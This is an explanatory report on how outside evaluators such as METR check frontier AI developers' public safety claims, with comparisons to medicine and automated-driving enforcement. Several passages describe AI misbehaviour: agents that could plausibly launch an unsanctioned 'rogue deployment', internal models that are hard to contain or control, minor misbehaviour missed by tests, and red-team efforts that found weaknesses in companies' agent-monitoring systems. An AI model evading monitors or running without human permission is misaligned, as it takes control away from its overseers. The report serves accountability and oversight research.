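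The way Anthropic ran the survey also made reassuring answers more likely. It followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, so it would not have noticed if someone had ticked the lowest box by mistake. One survey heading referred to abilities "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR found no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it read only summaries of the follow-up conversations.

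METR also objected to the argument itself, because ruling out full replacement of a researcher doesn't rule out the danger. An AI system could speed up progress enormously by running every experiment while people chose the direction of the research.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating dangerous research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. A survey like this one might give the same reassuring result for a dangerous model.

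### Two versions of the review

On 27 April METR sent Anthropic two versions of its review, one assessing the risk report as it stood and the other assuming that Anthropic would make certain corrections.

| Point | Original review | Updated review |
|---|---|---|
| The missing survey answer | Significant issue | Removed, because METR expected Anthropic to disclose it |
| The report left out that the software improvements were "modest" | Minor issue | Removed, because METR expected Anthropic to add the word |
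| Presentation of the evidence overall | Significant issue | No issues |
| Survey answers too coarse; partial automation ignored | Significant issues | Unchanged |
| Conclusion that the risk is very low | Agrees, but finds the report's evidence inadequate | Unchanged |

The word "modest" matters because the employees had ruled out only that small improvements would let the model replace a researcher. They had not ruled out that large improvements would, so the report slightly overstated their answer.

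Someone who reads only the summary of the updated review will learn that METR "did not have any issues" with how Anthropic presented the evidence. A footnote adds the condition that Anthropic would first correct the survey result. METR reduced the risk of misleading readers by publishing both versions, recommending the original and listing the differences in an appendix. The revised Grok 4.5 card did not list its changes.

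### What the company can cut or stop

Reviewers who can read everything are of limited use to the public if the company can block what they write. METR's agreements with developers have differed considerably on this point.

| Work | What METR could see | What the company could do to the published text | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of Anthropic's report, October 2025 | The full report, an internal staff review, checklist answers, one private interview | Check it before publication, on the informal understanding that this was to protect confidential information | No changes |
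| Review of one section, May 2026 | Non-public supporting evidence, the survey questions, written answers | Redact it, or veto it altogether | Neither |
| Pilot with four companies, February to March 2026 | Each company's best internal models and other non-public information | Redact or anonymise its own information, but not veto the report | Companies removed some details |
| METR staff inside Anthropic, from October 2026 | Tools and information much like those of Anthropic's own risk teams | Redact it within set categories, but not veto the findings | Work under way |

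An unused veto can still affect a review, because the reviewer knows about it while writing. METR accepted the veto in May because it was still trying out the process. It wanted future agreements to cover redactions only, as the October terms do.

In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 and could read five passages that the public version leaves out. It agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found several of the supporting claims weak. METR also noticed some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed, which suggested there might be more. METR said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

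In both March and May, METR's agreement depended partly on a record of public use. Unreleased models have no such record, so their reviewers need much more evidence from the company.

Anthropic announced the newer arrangement on 15 October. Six METR employees now work in its offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require METR to redact sensitive information in categories set in advance, but Anthropic also decides whether a particular fact belongs in one. A broad category, such as information that might help a competitor, could cover much of what readers need.

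METR's policy is to insist on the right to disclose that a company has made redactions and whether METR's findings depend on them. Because of that right, readers of its November assessment at least knew how much they were taking on trust.

Companies are also starting to promise outside review publicly. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could claim to have kept such a pledge by inviting one reviewer to read one document, so a buyer told that "independent experts" have checked a model still needs to know what those experts saw.

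AVERI, a non-profit that former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage launched in January 2026 to promote frontier AI auditing, has proposed a useful scale of four "AI assurance levels". At the lowest level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time, while at the highest they check the company continuously, with methods meant to work even if it tries to deceive them. METR's October 2025 review was probably near the bottom of this scale, because it lasted about ten weeks and relied largely on what Anthropic chose to provide. Permanent access brings METR closer to continuous checking, but it doesn't protect METR from deception on its own, because a company could hide a test result by keeping it off the systems that METR's staff can search.

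### METR's work at other companies

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the early 2026 pilot. METR tested their most capable internal models and read the models' full written reasoning. It wrote a private report for each company and, after the companies approved which non-public facts it could use, a single public report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents couldn't yet have made it very hard to shut down.

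METR was unusually open about the compromises behind that report. Any company could have withdrawn without public notice until it approved the use of its information. METR mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions, so some details were removed without readers being told. It set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

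METR stands by its conclusions, and it probably couldn't have got four competitors to take part without some concessions. One reader commented below the report that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". But a customer choosing between Google and OpenAI would have wanted the comparison that METR avoided.

METR sometimes tests the safeguards themselves. A METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. METR's *Updates* reports that in October 2026 one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, did the same at OpenAI, with similar results. Tests like these can catch errors that comparing documents can't, because a company's documents may all describe its monitoring as reliable even when it is easy to evade.

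### Parliament asks for the full text

On 27 November 2026 Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for the unredacted version of METR's November assessment. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused a week later in a letter titled *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White wrote that the redacted material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other AI developers. He accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR’s work" and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

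Byrne (2026) replied the same day, under the same title, to ask for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne pointed out that Anthropic's reason for the redactions is a reason not to publish the material, but doesn't prevent the company from showing it to a committee in confidence.

Byrne's distinction is sound, though Anthropic has some reasons for limiting access. Every extra copy increases the risk of a leak, and few MPs could judge an estimate of algorithmic progress without expert help. But the public currently has to rely on METR's account of what the hidden evidence shows, and a second reader with no connection to Anthropic would make that account easier to trust. The committee could, for instance, ask specialists from the UK AI Security Institute, which already works with Anthropic on the security of its models, to read the full text and report whether METR's summary is fair.

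White's letter also gave MPs a careful account of the speed-up. It included the restriction to "well-specified tasks" and the dates of the comparison, both of which the AP's sentence had left out.

### Whether METR can hold Anthropic to account

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too close to the company, too small, and too easy to remove. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated someone at a company would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest in auditing it.

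In METR's defence, it discloses these ties and takes no fees for its reviews. It had raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so offending a developer wouldn't bankrupt it, but it would lose the access it needs to do this work. It has published findings that Anthropic might have preferred to keep private, such as the missing survey answer. Yet it agreed with Anthropic's overall rating of the risk in October 2025 and in March, May and November 2026. An honest reviewer would have agreed if the risks were low, but a reviewer reluctant to fall out with the company might have agreed too, and the record so far doesn't show which description fits METR better.

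The shortage of staff is easier to fix. Anthropic also uses Accenture and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, as evaluators, and it is in early talks with Hugging Face. More reviewers would help most if several could read the same evidence and catch each other's mistakes. They would also need comparable methods. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has said inconsistent methods make results hard to compare.

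Gyges is right that Anthropic can end METR's access. Dario Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. Anthropic can refuse testing by a government institute, so it can refuse a non-profit like METR too. In September 2026 it declined to submit its latest model for testing by the UK institute, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026).

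Only a law can make review compulsory. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, but developers will still hire their own auditors. Anthropic aims to have a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence. If a regulator chose the evaluators and Anthropic couldn't remove them, the comparison with banks would be much closer.

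### One report at a time

Most outside reviews cover a single report, and some cover only one section. METR wasn't asked to examine the parts of the February 2026 risk report on chemical and biological weapons, and didn't. Those parts were affected by Anthropic's eleven months of unfiltered contractor conversations. METR might well have missed the gap in filtering too, even if it had reviewed them.

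METR did not set out in any of its reviews to compare a risk report with the launch post for the same model, or with what the company told investors. Anthropic's prospectus became public on 26 October 2026, while METR staff were working in its offices and finishing their assessment of its research speed. The banks selling the shares had a legal reason to check the prospectus, but METR had the technical knowledge and the private figures. In his essay, Amodei lists embedded evaluators' tasks as verifying that a company follows its safety practices and commitments, reporting incidents, and helping assess how models behave and how the company trains them, but he doesn't list checking public statements.

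Checking the launch post would add little work for a reviewer who already knows the private results. The post takes a few minutes to read, and the reviewer would quickly notice a missing "with safeguards on". The reviewer could send the company a list of sentences that the evidence doesn't support, and publish any that the company refused to change. The main drawback would be delay, since communications staff often rewrite a launch post until the last hour. A company could limit the delay by having the reviewer approve a fixed set of safety sentences in advance, after which staff could edit only the rest of the post.

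### Employees as readers

Employees can notice things that a reviewer wouldn't think to ask about. Under Anthropic's rule, at least 200 employees may see the unredacted risk report, so they can compare it with the public one. If each of 200 employees independently had a 1% chance of noticing and reporting a misleading sentence, the chance that at least one would report it is about 87%.

Real colleagues aren't independent, because they share assumptions about what readers already know, and those who own stock in the company have a financial reason to let a flattering sentence pass. Comparing the versions also won't reveal facts the writers never knew, such as the missing filter on contractors' conversations. An engineer who maintained the contractors' interface might have known about it, but had no particular reason to read a long risk report and spot the false assumption. A company is more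 likely to catch such mistakes if it sends each claim to the people who run the system it describes.

Outsiders can ask whether any employee has objected. During the 2025 review, METR asked Anthropic whether there had been any whistleblowing about the risk report or the documents it relied on. Anthropic replied that its whistleblowing policy covered the report, and that it had received no reports of anyone breaking its Responsible Scaling Policy in ways related to sabotage risks. A company's statement that it has received no complaints is weak evidence, because unhappy employees may not trust its complaints process. Private interviews are a better test, but METR held only one and would need far more.

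### What the law protects

SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report dangers or violations of the law, and from using contracts to silence them. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53. Misleading statements about catastrophic risk break SB 53, so an evaluator who sees a launch post contradict the test log about such a risk can report it as a violation.

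Employees can report to California's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and tell directors about such reports every quarter. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

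These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They exclude contractors, and probably also a communications writer who compares two drafts and notices that one omits "with safeguards on". The writer would still have some protection under an older California law, which covers any employee who reports a suspected violation to the government. Neither law is much help to someone who believes a statement is misleading but legal, such as an exaggerated claim about a model's accuracy on voting questions.

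Employees have a stronger incentive to report a company for misleading investors than to report it under SB 53, which offers no reward. The SEC pays whistleblowers from any department between 10% and 30% of the money it collects when its penalties exceed $1 million. An employee who found the same false sentence in a system card and a prospectus would therefore have more to gain from reporting the prospectus.

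### OpenAI's exit agreements

People who have just left a company know it well and no longer fear dismissal, but a contract can still keep them quiet. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Those who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly, refused, although the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

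Sam Altman apologised and said he hadn't known about the threat to people's shares. Vox then published company documents that bore his signature and gave OpenAI this power over shares. The signature made his apology harder to accept, though he may have signed without reading every clause. OpenAI dropped the clause and released former employees from their promises. In July, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that other OpenAI agreements discouraged staff from approaching regulators. The company replied that its policy protected their right to do so.

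While the agreements were secret, outsiders couldn't tell why former staff were silent. A researcher who left without comment might have had no concerns, or might have had serious ones but kept quiet because they had a family to support.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies to let staff raise concerns with their boards, regulators and independent experts, and with the public if no adequate process existed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal acts, while many of the risks they worried about weren't yet regulated. SB 53 partly addresses this gap by protecting covered employees who report a catastrophic danger even if the company has broken no law, but it doesn't protect them if they go to the press.

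### Doubts about unreleased models

On 24 November 2026 Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be safely released. Both companies reportedly have models that are far more powerful than their public ones and have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

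OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it may slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. In the responses Axios reported, neither company disputed that the doubts exist. But "many employees" could mean thirty people or a thousand, and an outsider can't tell how many of them have worked with the models in question.

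The public has few other sources on unreleased models, which have no launch post and usually no system card. Developers send California their summaries of risk from internal use in confidence, and Anthropic's risk reports come out only every few months. In a question published in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), the MP David Reed asked the British government about Anthropic's "decision" to pause the release of its next frontier model. The minister's reply on 3 December neither confirmed nor denied any such decision. It said that the UK institute continues to test the most capable models "prior to their deployment", which gives no assurance about a model that the company uses internally and never releases.

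An engineer at either company who thinks an internal model is out of control can report this to the Attorney General under SB 53's protection, if handling such risks is part of the engineer's job. The official who reads the report could compare it with the company's confidential summary of internal risks, if the Office of Emergency Services shares that summary. An engineer who tells a journalist the same thing may inform far more people, but has to rely on anonymity for protection.

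## What medicines and automated driving show about enforcement

So far, no authority appears to have penalised a frontier developer for telling officials one thing about a model and the public another. In medicine and automated driving, people have been able to compare the two accounts, and some companies have had to change their wording or stop operating.

### Seventy-four antidepressant trials

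The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell. Before a company runs a trial to support an application, it must register the trial with the FDA and specify how it will measure success. After the trial, it submits the results by that measure, along with raw data that the FDA's statisticians analyse themselves. A company therefore can't easily hide a disappointing trial from the FDA or switch to a more flattering measure after seeing the results. For many years, companies had much more freedom when they described the same trials to doctors.

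*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's reviews of trials of 12 antidepressants with the journal articles about the same trials. The reviews covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients. The researchers looked for an article about each trial and, if they found none, asked the drug company whether one existed.

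| FDA's judgement of the trial | Article agreed with the FDA | Article presented the trial as positive | No article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (38 trials) | 37 | n/a | 1 |
| Negative or questionable (36 trials) | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who read every article would have found 51 trials, of which 48 (94%) appeared positive. The FDA had judged only 38 of the 74 trials positive (51%).

In the 11 trials that changed from disappointing to positive, the medicine had shown no statistically significant benefit on the main measure the company chose in advance. The articles presented a different result as if it had been the main one. Nine omitted the original result, and two gave it less prominence. If all 11 had reported it properly, 73% of the published trials would have been positive, still well above 51% because 22 disappointing trials were never published.

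The articles also made the medicines look about a third more effective. Researchers measure an antidepressant's effect by taking the difference in average scores between patients on the medicine and patients on a placebo, then dividing it by the standard deviation, a measure of how much patients' scores vary. The effect was 0.41 in the articles and 0.31 in the FDA's data. On a depression scale with a standard deviation of 8 points, that would be a benefit of 3.3 points instead of 2.5. The medicines still worked better than a placebo overall. Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether the companies had failed to submit papers or the journals had rejected them.

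A 2022 follow-up by Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, examined 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. All 15 positive trials were published as positive. Of the 15 negative trials, 7 (47%) were published as negative, compared with 11% for the older medicines. (The 11% is 4 of 37 trials in the follow-up, but the original paper's figures give 3 of 36, or 8%.) The exaggeration of the medicines' effect fell from 0.10 for the older medicines to 0.05 for the newer ones.

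Two medicines accounted for most of the remaining problem. Five of the six unpublished trials were of vilazodone. For desvenlafaxine, researchers combined two negative trials in one article and used a different method for handling patients who dropped out, which produced a significant benefit. The article also reported the results of each trial separately, but only from the fifth page of the results section.

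The rules changed between the two groups of medicines. In 2005, leading medical journals began to require trials to be registered in advance, and a 2007 US law made companies register trials publicly and led to basic results being published. Turner and colleagues think these rules probably played a major part in the improvement, though lawsuits and bad publicity may have helped. The threat of fines can't explain much of it, because the government had left more than $5 billion in accrued fines uncollected.

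The FDA had the unfavorable results long before doctors did. It approved the first of the 12 older medicines in 1987, and outside researchers published the comparison 21 years later. They used reviews from the FDA's website and others that colleagues had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act.

### What a company may add to the label

The FDA also approves a label for each medicine, which states what the medicine treats, in which patients, at what dose and with what risks. A company can advertise facts that aren't on the label if they are consistent with it. The FDA (2018) published guidance on how it judges consistency, and FDAnews' *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Medical Product Communications* (2018) summarises it as a three-factor test. The table applies the factors to an invented medicine, approved for adults with depression who take it every day and avoid alcohol.

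| Factor | Consistent claim | Inconsistent claim |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the conditions of use match the label | "Many adults with depression improved within two weeks" | "It helps teenagers with depression" |
| Whether the claim changes the balance of risks and benefits in a way that could cause harm | "Side effects in a year-long study matched those on the label" | "A few drinks won't matter" |
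| Whether the label's directions are enough for safe use in the way described | "It still works after a year of daily use" | "Take it only on bad days" |

A claim must satisfy all three factors, which overlap. "Take it only on bad days" fails the third because the label explains only daily use, and it also fails the first. A consistent claim must also have sound evidence behind it and not mislead. In return, the company gets some legal protection, because the FDA doesn't treat a consistent claim by itself as evidence that the company is selling the medicine for a new use, according to Dorsey & Whitney's *FDA Issues Guidance on Drug and Device Manufacturer Communications* (2018).

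Companies can face large penalties for promoting a medicine beyond its label. In 2012 GlaxoSmithKline pleaded guilty to criminal charges and agreed to pay $3 billion over its conduct with several medicines. One charge was that it had promoted Paxil, one of the 12 antidepressants, for patients under 18, although the FDA had never approved it for them. Prosecutors could compare the promotion with the label, so they didn't have to settle what "safe" or "effective" meant in general.

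### Tesla's letters and its advertisements

Tesla sells driver-assistance software that can steer a car and control its speed while a human driver supervises. Engineers call this Level 2 on a scale from 0 to 5. In November 2020 Tesla wrote to the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) that a test version of its "Full Self-Driving" software was "not capable of recognizing or responding" to emergency vehicles, construction zones and road debris, among other things, according to Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021). A month later Tesla added that the system would still be Level 2 after its release to all customers.

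In March 2021, California DMV officials asked a director of Tesla's Autopilot software about Elon Musk's claim that Teslas would drive themselves that year. Their memo records the answer as "Elon's tweet does not match engineering reality." The memo became public because the DMV released the records to PlainSite, a legal advocacy group, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Tesla engineer told California DMV that Elon Musk overstated self-driving capability* (2021).

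Two months later, Tesla's website was advertising a system designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat", as quoted in California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). Tesla could gain from both descriptions, like the developer in Farrell and Gibbons's theory who tells customers that its system is powerful and regulators that it is modest. Buyers paid extra for a car that seemed able to drive itself, and California regulates Level 2 cars less strictly than autonomous ones.

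The DMV began investigating Tesla in 2021, accused it of false advertising the next year, and amended its complaint in November 2023. Tesla replied that the DMV had known about both product names for years and had implicitly approved them by doing nothing. Tesla also claimed a constitutional right to free speech, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Tesla’s response to the DMV’s false-advertising allegations* (2023).

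An administrative law judge heard the case over five days in July 2025 and ruled against Tesla. Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling* quotes the judge's findings that "Autopilot" followed "a long but unlawful tradition" of misleading customers through ambiguity, and that "Full Self-Driving" was "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual". The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. On 16 December 2025 the DMV accepted the findings but gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the word "Autopilot" before any suspension of its dealer licence.

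Tesla complied by no longer using "Autopilot" in its Californian marketing. It had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". The California DMV announced that it would not suspend either licence (*Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026). But on 13 February, four days before that announcement, Tesla had gone to court to overturn the finding. The company called the order "deeply flawed", according to Konnath's *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser* (2026). The suit still appears to be pending.

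Tesla's best argument is that nobody could buy or use the features without seeing repeated statements that they don't make a car autonomous. It also says the DMV called no consumers as witnesses and relied almost entirely on one law professor, according to KFI AM 640's *Tesla Sues California DMV Over Self-Driving Ad Dispute* (2026). The warnings probably informed many buyers, but Electrek, which is openly critical of Tesla, reports that the company's own poll found about a third of buyers at least partly confused by the names. Warnings that leave that many buyers confused aren't enough, because those drivers may stop watching the road.

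Buyers who sued Tesla themselves have had more trouble. They object to a statement on its website that cars sold since October 2016 had all the hardware they needed to drive themselves. In April 2026 Musk acknowledged that millions of cars built between early 2019 and early 2023 don't have it, as Bloomberg's *Musk Offers Amends for Teslas Lacking the Ability to Self-Drive* (2026) reports. Yet in October a federal appeals court stopped the buyers from suing as a group because they couldn't show that all of them had seen the statement. The DMV won its case without having to prove what each buyer had read. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) notes that the appeals court didn't decide whether the statement was false. The buyers have asked the full court to reconsider.

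Tesla (2026) gave investors another account in its report for the first quarter of 2026, writing that to its knowledge "no government agency in any ongoing investigation has concluded that any wrongdoing occurred". The DMV had concluded four months earlier that wrongdoing had occurred. Tesla's sentence may be accurate, since the DMV's case was finished and therefore no longer "ongoing", and Tesla could argue that a finding without a penalty wasn't material. But the report's note on legal proceedings doesn't mention the finding, and an investor who read only that note would probably not guess that it existed.

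In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Tesla also said that existing laws protect consumers from deceptive advertising of Level 2 cars used for paid rides, and called further rules "redundant". The DMV's case partly supports this, because existing law did cover the misleading names, but Tesla did not finish changing the wording until four years and nine months after the May 2021 advertising.

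### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise told reporters that its car had braked hard to reduce the impact, and showed some of them a video that ended before the car dragged the pedestrian. By the next morning many of its staff knew about the dragging, but the company didn't correct its account to the press.

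That day Cruise met officials, including some from the DMV, by video call. Its staff tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection, and none of them mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise maintained that it had shown the DMV the full video, while the DMV said it had not seen the dragging. Cruise's written crash report to the federal road-safety regulator also left out the dragging. The DMV learned of it from another government agency, received the full video on 13 October, and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

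| Authority | Penalty | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| California DMV, October 2023 | Suspension of driverless permits | Risk to the public, and misrepresentation of the technology's safety |
| California Public Utilities Commission, 2024 | $112,500 | Withholding information about the crash |
| Federal road-safety regulator, September 2024 | $1.5 million | Incomplete crash reports |
| US Justice Department, November 2024 | $500,000 | A false report to federal investigators |

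A law firm hired by Cruise blamed poor leadership, mistakes of judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that staff had set out to deceive them. Cruise paid the firm, which is a reason for caution, but the explanation is believable because a company that planned to hide the dragging is unlikely to have tried to play the full video. Some staff apparently expected the video to make an explanation unnecessary. A bad internet connection is a weaker explanation for the written report, which was the subject of the prosecutors' case.

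The fines came to about $2.1 million, a small sum for a subsidiary of General Motors. The suspension did far more damage. Cruise soon stopped its driverless service nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing the cost and growing competition.

### What made enforcement possible

In all of these cases, someone could put the company's public account next to something that the company couldn't easily rewrite.

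| Condition | Antidepressants | Tesla | Cruise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed reference | Trial plans, approved labels | Letters that put the system at Level 2 | Crash video |
| Access to evidence | Raw patient data | The advertisements and the cars' actual abilities | The full video, after 11 days |
| Power over sales | The FDA can refuse approval | The DMV can suspend a dealer licence | The DMV can suspend permits |
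| Time needed | 21 years from the first approval to the published comparison | Nearly five years to change the wording | 22 days to the suspension, 13 months to the last fine |

Regulators' power over sales seems to have changed companies' behaviour more than fines did. Tesla's US revenue was $10.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026. If a tenth of that came from California, 30 days without sales there would have put roughly $350 million at risk. Tesla had defended the name "Autopilot" for years, but stopped using it in California within two months of the DMV's decision.

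The regulator also needed someone to notice the mismatch. Academics noticed it in the antidepressant case, and two agencies that talked to each other noticed it in the Cruise case. Because both mismatches were noticed, these cases can't show how many similar ones haven't been.

### Whether this would work for AI models

AI models have no approved label. The nearest documents are the EU's Model Reports and the frameworks and reports that SB 53 requires, but developers write these and no regulator has to approve the wording. A short reference could still serve as a label, such as the main claim in Model M's safety case, which already names a version, an app, a type of harm and a limit of 2%. Judged against that claim, "In 300 tries, our chat app gave no harmful answers about chemical weapons" would pass the FDA's first factor, but "In testing, Model M gave no harmful answers about weapons"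 would fail because it also covers products without the filter and weapons other than chemical ones.

A medicine keeps the same formula for years, whereas Model M's maker replaced version 2.3 within weeks. A model's label would have to lapse whenever the model or its safeguards changed, until the developer had repeated the tests. Repeating a test with 300 automated requests is practical, but repeating one that takes outside experts three weeks is much less so. The rule could also do harm if a developer had to leave a faulty filter in place while waiting for new results. A drug company can add a stronger warning to a label before the FDA has approved the change. AI developers could similarly release urgent safety fixes at once and report the new test results afterwards.

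The number of uses is a harder problem. An antidepressant treats a few conditions, while people use one chatbot for tax questions, computer code and advice about a divorce. No regulator could approve a claim about each use. A label could cover only the most severe risks and the main ways people access the model. Doctors can legally prescribe a medicine for a use that isn't on its label, but the company can't promote it for that use. A similar rule for AI would let people use a model for untested purposes but stop the developer from claiming it is safe for those purposes. A hospital with an unusual use would know that nobody had tested the model for that use, but would still have to do the testing itself.

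Outsiders can repeat many AI tests cheaply, an advantage over medicine, but only if the developer keeps the old version and its exact configuration. An investigator checking a March claim in December can't rerun the test if the company has deleted the model. Registering test plans in advance would also help. If Model M's testers had to file their plan for 300 attempts before they began, they couldn't quietly add 13 more to get under the limit.

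Delay may be the greatest obstacle to enforcement. OpenAI went from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.2 between July and November 2026, so a case as slow as Tesla's would end with an order about a model that nobody had used for years. The order could still restrict the company's future claims, but it would come too late to protect the model's customers. The DMV acted against Cruise in three weeks because it could suspend the permits first and settle the details later. SB 53 gives California no such power over a model. The European Commission has a power closer to the DMV's, since it can ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model and fine it for refusing. But acting quickly increases the risk of a mistake. A regulator that withdrew a widely used model because of a misread test could harm many businesses that depend on it.

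The antidepressant study would be difficult to repeat for AI in California, because the law exempts developers' summaries of internal risk from public-records requests. There are good reasons to keep a summary secret while a model is new, but they weaken once the model is obsolete. If the state released the summaries after a few years, without any details that would still help an attacker, researchers could compare them with what each company told the public at the time.
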